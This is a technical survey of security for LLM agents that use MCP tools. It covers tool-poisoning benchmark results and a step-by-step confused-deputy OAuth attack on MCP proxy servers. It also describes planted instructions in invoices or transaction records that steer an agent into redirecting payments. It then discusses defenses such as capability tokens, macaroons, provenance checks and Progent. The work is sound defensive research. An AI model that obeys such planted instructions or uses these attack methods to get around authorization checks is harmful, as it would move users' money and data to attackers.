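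Wang and colleagues wrote 1,348 such cases around the tools of 45 real servers and tested them on 20 model configurations. The models proposed the attacker's call 36.5% of the time on average, and o1-mini, the most vulnerable, did so 72.8% of the time. Every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. The most successful type of attack, at 46.7%, kept the user's intended call but changed one argument, such as the recipient of an email. Payloads from an older benchmark, written for tool results, almost never worked when placed in tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the old payloads giving a command without specifying when to carry it out.

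In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran real tools and checked what had changed afterward. Instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 20.21% of the time on average across ten models, ranging from 0% for Llama 3.3 70B to 66.89% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The average across all twelve types of attack was 40.35%. In the most successful type, at 76.5%, the malicious tool listed an argument it had no use for, such as the name of the model, and the agent filled it in without any instruction to do so.

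Both of these 2025 studies concluded that stronger models were often easier to attack because they follow instructions better, but newer results don't fit that pattern. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 and found an overall attack success rate of 22.9%. Amazon Nova Pro had the highest rate, at 49.7%, while Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were all below 2%, compared with 14.5% for the older Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor. This suggests that what a developer trains for matters more than a model's general strength. The low rates may understate the risk, because the attacks came from published techniques that the models may have seen in training, and CAISI's tests on AgentDojo showed how much an attack written for a particular model can raise the success rate.

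Shaikh and Montaruli also tested whether the framework around the model helped, using eleven frameworks and a direct connection to a model. None checked tool descriptions for malicious content. Pydantic AI did better than most, at 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happens to stop a malicious tool from replacing a legitimate one. The researchers also wrote a simple scanner, which caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

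They reported the problem to four organizations in five disclosures, and the organizations rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. But someone who installs a weather tool has probably decided only to trust its forecasts, not to let its author give instructions about their files.

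MCP lets a server declare that a tool only reads data, or that it may destroy some. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post stresses that these annotations are hints, since a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The post adds that a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can use. Searching a mailbox becomes much more dangerous when another server supplies a tool that can send the results to a stranger. Each MCP token covers a single server, so no token can limit how the agent combines tools from different servers.

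## How an MCP proxy server becomes a confused deputy

Many remote MCP servers hold little data of their own. Their tools call an outside service, such as an accounting site, where the user already has an account. MCP's documentation calls this kind of server a proxy server. In OAuth, the proxy is both the authorization server for the agents' clients, registering them and issuing their tokens, and a client of the outside service, which gives it a token for each user's account. The proxy is registered with the outside service as a single application with a fixed client ID, no matter how many agents connect through it.

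Developers build proxies largely because outside services rarely let unknown clients register themselves, a feature called dynamic registration. *When MCP Meets OAuth*, a 2025 study by the security company Obsidian Security, reports that only 27 of 660 authorization servers supported it. A proxy's operator can instead register once by hand and then let agents register with the proxy. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 relied on another service's authorization in this way.

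### Four conditions for the attack

The Model Context Protocol security guidance describes an attack that lets a stranger use a proxy as if they were one of its users. It requires all of these conditions:

- The proxy uses a single fixed client ID at the outside service.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically and gives each one its own ID.
- After the user's first approval, the outside service stores a consent cookie in the user's browser and stops asking.
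- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each new client before it sends the browser to the outside service.

The first three are ordinary design choices. Remembering consent, for example, saves people from approving the same application every time they log in. It becomes a problem here because the outside service remembers consent for the proxy as a whole, and the proxy accepts new clients that the user has never heard of.

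### Where the authorization codes go

An older version of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* includes diagrams that trace the authorization codes through the attack. Suppose a proxy has the client ID `mcp-proxy` at an accounting service. A user has already connected her own agent through the proxy, so her browser holds the service's consent cookie.

1. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address at `attacker.com` as the place to send authorization codes.
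2. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization for this client.
3. The user clicks the link. Her browser reaches the accounting service with a request from `mcp-proxy` and the consent cookie, so the service skips its consent page.
4. The accounting service sends a code through the browser to the proxy, which exchanges it for a token to the user's account.
5. The proxy creates a code of its own and sends it through the browser to `attacker.com`, the address registered for the client that started the authorization.
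6. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for an MCP token and can now call the proxy's tools as the user.

The accounting service's code and token both go to the proxy, as they should. The attacker gets only the proxy's code but can exchange it for an MCP token, and the proxy uses the accounting token on behalf of whoever holds the matching MCP token. The secret that normally protects a stolen code doesn't help, because the attacker's client started the authorization and so the attacker generated the secret.

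The proxy is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. The user gave it access to her accounts so that her own agent could work with them, and the proxy used that access for someone who had none. The attacker supplied only a return address, much as the Tymshare user supplied only a file name. The accounting service's check passed because `mcp-proxy` had the user's permission, and the service couldn't tell apart the clients behind that ID. The cookie also works as ambient authority, since the browser attaches it to the request no matter who wrote the link.

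The compiler in Hardy's case misused authority that its operator had given it, whereas the proxy misuses authority that belongs to its users. Everyone who has connected through a vulnerable proxy is therefore a possible victim, though the attacker has to get each of them to click a link.

### The required remedies

The main remedy is a consent page on the proxy. The proxy must record which client IDs each user has approved and check this record before sending the user's browser to the outside service. If the user has not approved the client, the page must show the client's name, the permissions it would get at the outside service, and the return address. In the example, the user would see a request from an unfamiliar client at `attacker.com` before her browser reached the accounting service.

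This removes the fourth condition, which is enough to stop the attack as described, but it depends on the user reading the page. An attacker can register a client under a familiar name, so the return address may be the only visible sign that something is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that 72 of their 119 servers didn't show that address.

The guidance also requires the proxy to match return addresses exactly and protect the consent state. Without these measures, an attacker could get around the consent page, though neither measure removes any of the four conditions.

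The proxy must check that the return address exactly matches the registered one, without allowing wildcards. Otherwise, an attacker could exploit an approval the user has already given by sending them a link with the approved client's ID but a different return address. The proxy would find the ID in its record, skip the consent page, and send the code to the attacker.

Protecting the consent state ensures that the right person gave consent. Obsidian Security found that attackers could approve their own client on the proxy's consent page, copy the resulting link to the outside service, and send it to a victim. The link took the victim's browser straight to the outside service without showing the proxy's page, so the proxy had a record of the attacker's consent but not the victim's.

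To prevent this, the proxy must generate a random state value for each authorization and tie it to the browser in which the user gave consent. When a browser returns from the outside service, the proxy compares the state in the request with the one tied to that browser and rejects the request if they don't match. The proxy must not set the cookie that carries this value until the user approves. Each value must work only once and expire soon, for example after ten minutes.

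The names of consent cookies also need to start with `__Host-`, which prevents other sites under the same domain from setting them. Obsidian Security showed why by simulating the takeover of a subdomain of the website builder Wix. From there, an attacker could place their own consent cookie in a victim's browser, and the proxy's comparison would succeed because both values came from the attacker.

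Obsidian Security also recommends accepting only certain return addresses at registration, such as those of known applications. Some operators already do this. It narrows the second condition, since a stranger can still register but can't direct codes to their own website.

### Flaws in deployed proxies

GitHub's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) describes a case that met all four conditions. FastMCP is a Python library for building MCP servers, and its documentation explained how to let users log in through Microsoft's Entra ID. Entra ID doesn't support dynamic registration, so the FastMCP server registered clients itself and used one fixed ID with Microsoft. Versions before 2.13.0 didn't ask users to consent to each client.

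By the following spring, FastMCP had a consent page, but GitHub's *FastMCP* (2026) reports that versions before 3.2.0 didn't check whether the browser returning from the login service was the one used to give consent. An attacker could therefore approve their own client and pass the next link to a victim. The tester confirmed the attack only for logins through GitHub, but judging by the code, it would probably also work with any login service that skips repeated consent.

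The payments company Square had the same weakness in its server, which also had a consent page. If a merchant who had connected before clicked once, the attacker gained access to the merchant's transaction history and bank account details, among other things. Square had already learned of the flaw from someone else when Obsidian Security reported it. Its first fix restricted return addresses for new registrations only, so a client that an attacker had registered earlier still worked. Obsidian Security sent its reports on this and other servers in July and August 2025, and the companies had fixed the flaws by late September.

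The larger study by Zhou and colleagues suggests that these were not isolated mistakes. At 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could register a client with any return address, and this flaw accounts for seven of the nine entries the researchers obtained in the public CVE catalog of vulnerabilities. An attacker who got past any consent page on these servers could receive the code. But some of the servers may not be proxies, and others may still show the user a consent page, so one click would not necessarily compromise an account at all 114.

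### What the deprecation of dynamic registration changes

The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecated dynamic registration, the second condition. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), it remains part of the specification, but new software shouldn't adopt it. The maintainers can remove it no earlier than the first revision released on or after July 28, 2027.

Until then, Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* tells clients to fall back on dynamic registration when an authorization server offers it but doesn't support client ID metadata documents, the preferred replacement. Proxies therefore have a reason to keep dynamic registration. When Obsidian Security checked after the November 2025 revision, only 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers supported metadata documents. Deprecation also doesn't change proxies that are already running, and according to the Model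 Context Protocol guidance, the attack still applies to any proxy that supports dynamic registration.

Switching to metadata documents doesn't by itself make a proxy safe. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025), the proposal behind the change, lets a server accept either only trusted domains or any client whose ID is a secure web address. If a proxy accepts any client and doesn't ask the user for consent, an attacker doesn't need to impersonate a well-known client. The attacker can publish a valid document at `attacker.com` that lists a return address on the same site, and the proxy would send its authorization code there. Exact matching doesn't prevent this, because the address matches the one in the document.

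The Model Context Protocol specification requires proxies with a fixed client ID to get consent for each "dynamically registered client", while the security guidance requires consent for every client. A developer who reads only the specification could conclude that clients registered in other ways don't need consent. The guidance has the safer rule. A Model Context Protocol blog post on registration explains that a server has to decide whether to trust a client's identity however the client registers.

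Metadata documents could eventually remove the need for many proxies. If the accounting service accepted them, each agent could connect to it under its own ID, and the service would record consent for that agent alone. Obsidian Security expects more companies to build MCP directly into their services for this reason.

### Token passthrough

A proxy receives a token from its client and needs a token for the outside service. The easiest design, called token passthrough, uses one token for both. The client sends a token that the outside service's authorization server issued, and the proxy forwards it without checking whether it was meant for the proxy.

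MCP forbids token passthrough, partly because it defeats audience binding. A thief can use the proxy to extract data with a token stolen from another service. The outside service may also rely on the proxy to check the token, leaving it unchecked by either.

The Model Context Protocol guidance also gives practical reasons for keeping tokens separate. If clients hold tokens that work directly at the outside service, they can bypass the proxy and any limits or monitoring it applies. The proxy may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the outside service's logs may show the wrong source for requests, which makes a theft harder to investigate. The guidance adds that a simple proxy without limits may need them later, and that they are easier to add if the tokens were separate from the start.

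One of the proxy servers that Obsidian Security examined, whose operator it doesn't name, shows how passthrough makes the proxy attack worse. The proxy had no consent page, and the outside service had turned off its own for the proxy. The token an attacker obtained also contained the victim's username and access key for the service behind the proxy, so the attacker could call that service directly.

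The remedy is to use two tokens. The client's token works only at the proxy, which gets a separate token from the outside service's authorization server for its own requests. Someone who steals the client's token can't use it directly with the outside service, and the operator can block the thief at the proxy.

The proxy also has to set the correct audience in the tokens it issues. GitLab's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) reports that FastMCP versions before 2.14.2 ignored the server address the client requested and used a general base address instead. A token issued for one MCP server could therefore work at another.

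### An approved client with a misled model

These remedies ensure that the user has approved the client and that each token goes to the right server, but they don't check what the model asks the client to do. Suppose the user has approved her own agent on the proxy's consent page, and the agent reads an invoice containing a planted instruction to change a supplier's bank account number. If the model follows the instruction, the client sends the request with a valid token, and the proxy uses its own token for the accounting service to make the change.

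This time the attacker didn't need to register a client or steal a code. The consent page could show the user which permissions the agent would have, but not which account numbers the agent would later enter.

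## Capability tokens checked at every tool call

An MCP access token works for many calls, whatever arguments the model chooses. Several research systems instead require a separate permission for each call. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes one in which the model can propose a call but has no standing credentials to make it.

AgentCap puts three pieces of ordinary software between the model and its tools. A wrapper receives each call the model proposes. A policy engine compares the call with the developer's rules and, if they allow it, issues a signed token. A gateway checks the token and forwards the call to the MCP server. The design assumes that an attacker can't tamper with these components and that the agent has no other route to the tools.

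### What the token contains

| Fields | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Agent, session | Limit who can use the token, and in which run |
| Action, resource, declared intent | Identify the permission, such as writing to `bank_account/transfers` in order to pay a bill |
| Time of issue, expiry, call budget | Limit how long the token lasts and how many calls it permits |
| Trust score, prerequisites, forbidden groups | Record the conditions under which the engine issued it |
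| Token identifier, audit record | Connect the token to an entry in the log |

The policy engine signs these fields with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can detect a change to them, but only the engine can produce a valid signature.

Before issuing a token, the engine tests seven conditions in this order:

1. AgentCap hasn't sandboxed the agent, which it does after repeated anomalies.
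2. The requested tool matches a capability in the developer's catalog.
3. Any protected arguments come from an acceptable source.
4. The declared intent is on the list for that capability.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds a valid token, from the same session, for every prerequisite capability.
7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.

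Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept that a misled model can declare whichever permitted intent suits the attacker, because the model supplies the intent itself. The declared intent ties a token to one of the purposes the developer approved, but it isn't evidence that the call serves that purpose.

The gateway then verifies the signature and checks that the token hasn't expired, hasn't been revoked, and has calls left. The agent presenting the token must be the one the token names, and the call must match the action and resource the token specifies.

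### An honest payment and a planted one

In AgentCap's banking policy, the rule for the `send_money` tool accepts two intents, `pay_bill` and `send_payment`. The agent needs a trust score of at least 0.8 and a valid token for `get_balance`. The resulting token permits one call within 30 seconds. The rule also lists the recipient as a protected argument, so something in the trusted context, such as the user's request, must support it.

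Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $50 to account 4471, which belongs to her friend Maria.

1. The model asks to check the balance. The engine issues a token for that, and the gateway runs the call.
2. The model proposes `send_money` with recipient 4471, amount 50 and intent `send_payment`.
3. The engine finds 4471 in the user's request. The other conditions also hold, so it issues a token.
4. The wrapper presents the token with the call. The gateway accepts it and forwards the payment, which uses up the token.

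Suppose the agent also reads the user's recent transactions. The sender of each transaction writes its description, and one sender claims there that a $500 bill to account 9902 is overdue. In response, the model proposes the payment with the intent `pay_bill`. That intent is on the list, and the agent has checked the balance. But 9902 appears only in a field that the policy marks as untrusted, so the call fails the third condition and the engine issues no token.

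This rule is more flexible than ScopeGate's list of approved accounts, because the user can name a payee the developer has never heard of. But it protects only the recipient, not the amount, so a planted record that raised Maria's payment from $50 to $5,000 would pass. It also doesn't work well when the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, because the account number is in the file, not the request. The policy must either distrust the file and block an honest payment, or trust it and let anyone who can edit it choose the recipient.

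Each refusal lowers the agent's trust score by 30% under the default settings. A score that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.56 and then to 0.392, where the agent loses write access. A third refusal lowers the score to 0.274, and AgentCap sandboxes the agent. This restrains an agent that keeps probing the policy, but it could also help an attacker who just wants to stop payments. A normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so after one refusal the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to get back to the 0.8 that `send_money` requires.

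AgentCap's token has no field for argument values. The engine approves a payment to 4471, but the token it issues permits any single write to `bank_account/transfers`. AgentCap relies on its wrapper to send the arguments that the engine checked. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) instead puts a hash of the exact action in the token, so a token for one payment wouldn't work for another. IntentFlow, described by Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), hashes the tool name and arguments at approval. It recomputes the hash just before the tool runs and refuses the call if the two differ.

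### Tracing where an argument came from

The third condition is a provenance check, a rule about the source of a value. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* why such a rule should apply to individual arguments. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but should not influence the recipient. A rule applied to the whole call must either block the task or let the page's content determine the recipient.

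PACT gives each tool-call argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content. A target needs a more trusted source than content does. When the agent combines several values, the result gets the trust level of the least trusted one, so an attacker's address stays untrusted after passing through a few tools. In a controlled test, PACT stopped every attack with this tracking and 80% without it.

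Finding out where a value came from is difficult because a language model produces text without a record of its sources. PACT compares each argument with earlier text and asks another language model about ambiguous cases. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right source to 77.4%. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, it stopped all the attacks but reduced utility from 59.8% to 46.4%. The attack result is weak evidence because Fan and colleagues used only 27 attacks, and their percentages imply that 24 of these failed against the undefended agent.

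A check that only looks for an argument's text in the user's request can also approve the wrong value. Suppose the user writes, "Check whether the bill from account 9902 is genuine, then pay Maria." The number 9902 is now in trusted text, so the check would accept it as a recipient. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) therefore proposes tracing the facts from which the agent derived an argument, including the intermediate steps. IntentFlow's prototype similarly accepts any value that appears word for word in the request, even a fragment such as `ager@company.com` from the address of the user's manager.

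A value can also come from a trusted source and still be wrong. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the user asks the agent to send a summary to her manager, and the model picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A provenance check accepts the address because the company maintains the directory. IntentFlow also uses a language model to extract a list of what the user asked for from the request, then compares the address with that list. On 50 cases of this kind, provenance checks alone allowed every wrong call. IntentFlow blocked them all and allowed all 50 matching correct calls.

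In those tests, IntentFlow was given correct lists of what the user wanted and used a hand-compiled directory to translate phrases such as "my manager". When it had to interpret less tidy names for web endpoints, it blocked 16 of 30 legitimate requests. AgentCap has no comparable step. Its list of permitted intents would show that the user wants to send a payment, but not to whom.

### Macaroons and the chain of keyed hashes

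AgentCap's tokens derive partly from macaroons, credentials that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed for cloud services (*Macaroons*, 2014). The holder of a macaroon can narrow its permissions without contacting the service that issued it. Each macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats, and a signature.

The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key or work out the key from the value. Birgisson and colleagues use the example of a service that stores data in numbered chunks and has a secret key *K*.

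1. The service picks a random number *N* and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *N*). It gives *N* and *s*₀ to a client. This macaroon opens every chunk.
2. The client wants to share only chunks 100 to 500. It computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "chunk ∈ {100..500}") and passes on *N*, the caveat and *s*₁. It leaves out *s*₀.
3. The recipient wants to let someone else read those chunks but not change them. It computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation == read") and passes on *N*, both caveats and *s*₂.

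When the last holder makes a request, the service starts from *K* and recomputes the three values from the text in the macaroon. It allows the request if the final value matches *s*₂ and the request satisfies both caveats.

The last holder can't remove the read-only caveat, because the macaroon would then need the signature *s*₁, which can't be computed from *s*₂. Editing or reordering the caveats also produces the wrong final value. The holder can add "chunk ∈ {1..1000}" but gains nothing, since a request must satisfy every caveat. Later caveats can therefore only narrow what the macaroon permits.

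Caveats can restrict a call's arguments, so a payment macaroon could require the recipient to be 4471. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that this works only if the service can interpret the condition. A caveat can also require proof from a third party. For example, a storage service might accept a macaroon only if it comes with a second, short-lived macaroon from a login service confirming that the user is Bob.

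Macaroons have two notable weaknesses. Anyone who gets a copy can use it, within its caveats. Only the issuing service can check one, because checking requires *K* and anyone with *K* could forge macaroons. Public-key signatures avoid the second problem but take longer to compute. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458.

### Passing authority from one agent to another

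Narrowing is useful when one agent splits a job among several others. An agent that only has to summarize some documents shouldn't inherit its supervisor's permission to change them.

In AgentCap, an agent can derive a child token from its own and give it to another agent in the same session, if the policy permits delegation between agents of those types. Let *a* be the parent token's action, *r* its resource, *b* its call budget, *e* its expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations it allows. The child's values, marked with a prime, must satisfy

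*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

Suppose a supervisor's token permits five reads of customer records in the next minute and two further delegations. The supervisor could give a worker a token for two reads in the next 20 seconds and one further delegation. It couldn't give the worker a token for changing records, or one that lasts longer than its own. The supervisor signs the worker's token. When the worker makes a call, the gateway follows the chain of tokens back to the original from the policy engine, checking each token's signature and limits and whether anyone has revoked it.

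Because the resource must stay the same, a supervisor with access to all customer records can't use this rule to share only one of them. A macaroon could do that with an extra caveat. The budget inequality compares each child only with its parent, so by itself it would let a supervisor with five calls give five to each of two workers. The gateway would need a shared count to keep the total at five.

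*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) applies macaroons to groups of agents. In its example, a user asks for the salary of the person leading Project Phoenix. A central server issues a macaroon that covers the project database and the personnel database. The coordinating agent copies it, adds a caveat that permits only the project database, and gives the copy to the agent that looks up the project's leader. It makes a separate copy for the agent that looks up the salary. Each agent's caveats list what it still permits, and the server allows only what appears in all the lists. If an agent forgets to list a needed permission, the server refuses the request, which is safer than listing prohibitions and forgetting one.

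Adding a caveat took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for the main alternative, in which an agent asks the authorization server for a narrower OAuth token at every step. The difference hardly matters yet because a complete request took 10.8 seconds on average, about ten of which were spent on the language models. Veski and colleagues expect it to matter more with faster models and larger groups of agents.

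CAPMAS assumes that the agents' code isn't malicious, even though their models may be misled. A malicious agent could write a more privileged agent's name into the chain, since the caveats don't prove who added them. *AIP* (2026) addresses this by having each agent sign its delegation with its own key, and verification fails if a delegation widens any permission. Veski and colleagues found that tokens in a similar scheme with nested signatures grew to more than 500 megabytes by 100 caveats, though they attribute this to repeatedly encoding one token inside another.

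Delegation rules control tokens but not the ordinary text that agents exchange. A worker that reads a planted instruction might repeat it in its report, and the supervisor might then act on it with its own token, becoming a confused deputy for an attacker who never received one. AgentCap accounts for hostile messages between agents, and the supervisor's call would still have to pass the policy checks, including a provenance check if the policy protects the argument.

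### Forbidden combinations

Some permissions, such as reading customer records and sending external email, are much more dangerous together than apart. MCP's tokens can't prevent such a combination across servers.

AgentCap's policy language lets a developer group capabilities and forbid an agent from holding tokens from two particular groups in the same session. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* also proposes deriving such prohibitions from company policy. *Bounded Agents* (2026) limits how far an agent may combine different domains. This limit, like those on irreversible effects and spending on computation, can only tighten as authority passes down a chain.

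AgentCap also includes a program that checks a policy before anyone uses it. For a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the program checked all 28 pairs, six of which the policy forbade. It found no permitted pair that combined sensitive data with external communication. It also showed that no agent could use `delete_customer`, because its prerequisites conflicted with the forbidden combinations.

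A rule about which tokens an agent may hold at the same time has to account for expired tokens, because customer records remain in the model's conversation after the token used to read them has expired. If the rule ignored expired tokens, the agent could read the records, wait for that token to expire, and then obtain a token for sending email.

### Results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on all 949 attacked cases in AgentDojo and on the 1,054 in InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. They ran two models, each with and without AgentCap.

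| Benchmark and model | Attack success | Utility under attack | Change in utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% to 5.09% | 73.61% to 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% to 0% | 75.68% to 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% to 8.63% | 74.10% to 69.92% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% to 0% | 72.96% to 69.92% | −2.0 points |

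The drops in utility without attacks are small in absolute terms. On AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, the drop is three tasks with GPT-4o and seven with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent's 51 cases without attacks, it is two with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Every check takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, so the software itself adds almost no delay.

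The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some only made the agent write something in its reply, which involves no tool call. Others changed arguments that the policy didn't protect. In the rest, the attacker's value came through a field that the policy's author had forgotten to label.

GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, with the same gaps, so the policies alone can't explain the zeros. GPT-5.4 must have failed to carry out the attacks that the policies would have let through, and it might not resist better ones. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao didn't test an attacker who adapts to AgentCap, and leave this for future work. Such an attacker could study the policy and target an unprotected argument, like the amount of a payment. CAISI's tests on AgentDojo suggest that the standard attacks are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

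Progent is a system that has a language model write the policy for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap and Progent had matching attack success rates, but AgentCap completed more of the user's tasks, both without attacks (78.35% against 68.04%) and under attack (74.88% against 59.64%). Progent's policies often limited arguments to values the model had anticipated, which blocked legitimate calls with other values.

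This comparison favors AgentCap. Its policy for each AgentDojo workplace was written after its developers had read the descriptions of the user tasks, while Progent had to produce its policies as the agent ran. AgentCap's policies were frozen before the tests and included no rules aimed at particular attacks, which is good practice, but developers in the real world wouldn't have a list of everything users will ask for. The results show that a careful policy for known tasks can stop most standard attacks with modest drawbacks, but they are weaker evidence of how well developers would write policies for unknown tasks.

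### Is AgentCap a capability system?

AgentCap's tokens are unforgeable and permit a specific action on a specific resource, and an agent can pass them on in a weaker form. Hardy's repaired compiler received its reference to the output file from the user, but in AgentCap the model still names a tool and a recipient, much as the Tymshare user named (SYSX)BILL. The wrapper then requests a token, and the policy engine checks whether the named target is acceptable.

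Miller and colleagues would probably not count this as an object-capability system, because in their model a program can't refer to a resource without having the authority to use it. They compare the certificates in SPKI, an older system, to keys that can be separated from the doors they open, because a certificate contains the resource's name but the name can also travel without the certificate. AgentCap's tokens are similar to SPKI certificates. One could also describe them as access-control decisions that expire after 30 seconds.

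The provenance check serves the same purpose as handing over a reference did in Hardy's compiler example. When the user gave the compiler a capability, it was clear who had chosen the file and that this person was allowed to write there. An account number is only text and shows neither, so AgentCap has to work out where it came from using labels on the user's request and the tool results. Someone who can only plant text can't choose the recipient if the labels are correct, but may be able to if one is missing, as some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o showed. A capability system doesn't have this weakness because planted text can't create a reference.

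AgentCap's delegation between agents is closer to the classic design, since a supervisor must explicitly give a worker a token. But AgentCap also checks which agent presents the token, whereas in an object-capability system, holding a reference is enough to use it. The check is a sensible precaution because the token is text, which a misled agent could copy into an email.

To get nearer to Hardy's solution, a developer could have the banking app let the user select payees and give the agent a separate reference for each, with no way to pay anyone else. An account number in a transaction record would then be useless to an attacker. But many users would rather type a request than select payees from a menu, and software would have to turn their words into references. If the payee's details were in an emailed bill, that software would have to decide whether to trust the email. The references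 also wouldn't control the amount paid, the kind of gap that Rajani and colleagues needed labels to close.

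## Working out which permissions a task needs

AgentCap's developers could write its policies in advance because they knew the tasks. When requests arrive as free text, writing a new policy by hand for each one would take longer than many of the tasks. Several recent systems therefore use a language model to turn the user's request into a set of permissions before the agent has read anything from outsiders. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against those permissions.

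### One request and three sets of permissions

Suppose Ben asks his agent, "Summarize this week's emails from Alice and send me the summary on Slack." His Slack handle is `ben`, but he doesn't mention it. A model might write any of these sets of permissions:

| Tool | Too narrow | Too wide | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_emails` | Sender is Alice | Any search | Sender is Alice |
| `get_slack_info` | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
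| `send_slack_msg` | Only to "me" | To anyone | Only to `ben` |
| `send_email` | Blocked | To anyone | Blocked |

The narrow set covers only what the request literally says, so the agent can read the emails but can't look up Ben's handle or send him the summary. The wide set lets the agent finish, but an instruction planted in one of the emails could also make it forward Ben's inbox to a stranger. The set that fits lets the agent finish and prevents that forwarding, though it doesn't control what the summary says.

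No model could have written the set that fits from the request alone, because the agent learns the handle only by calling `get_slack_info`.

### Progent's rules and the check on changes

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the permissions change as the agent works. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool, with conditions on its arguments. Forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

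Before Ben's agent starts, a model reads his request and the list of tools, then writes the first policy, which might allow Slack messages to anyone. After each tool call, a model decides, without seeing the result, whether the call could affect the permissions. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

Progent then compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that can check whether one policy allows any tool call that the other doesn't. If the new policy allows no new calls, the update is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. If it allows even one new call, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes ten permissions. For example, restricting Slack messages to `ben` is a narrowing. If a planted instruction leads the model to add `send_email`, the update is an expansion and won't take effect without approval.

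With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained utility on both benchmarks, but AgentCap's developers measured a larger loss in their own comparison.

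These tests imitated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. This is a demanding test of the model that writes the policies, because the solver never stopped anything. The low attack success rates show that the model seldom proposed a harmful expansion, even when the planted text told it to permit more tools. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different legitimate hotel, because Progent doesn't try to stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires.

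### MiniScope and the smallest set of scopes

Progent can restrict individual arguments. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, work instead with the OAuth scopes that services already offer. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the set includes scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope minimizes

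Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each call. The cost of a scope depends on how many of the service's methods it permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best set, because a service may offer several routes to the same method. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 methods.

The user must approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterward. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope prompts the user to approve full access to Gmail, including deletion, which the user can refuse.

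Zhu and colleagues also measured how well language models choose scopes. They wrote synthetic requests for ten real applications and gave each model the plan and a list of which scopes permit which calls. The models didn't have to interpret the user's wishes or resist an attacker. Even so, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the smallest sufficient set 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. Some answers granted too little for the plan, but the three stronger models mostly erred by granting too much. On requests involving several applications, GPT-5's scopes permitted 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's on average, and Qwen3-30B's permitted 2.19 times as many.

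Human developers make the same mistake. MiniScope found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete emails, although the interface described it as read-only.

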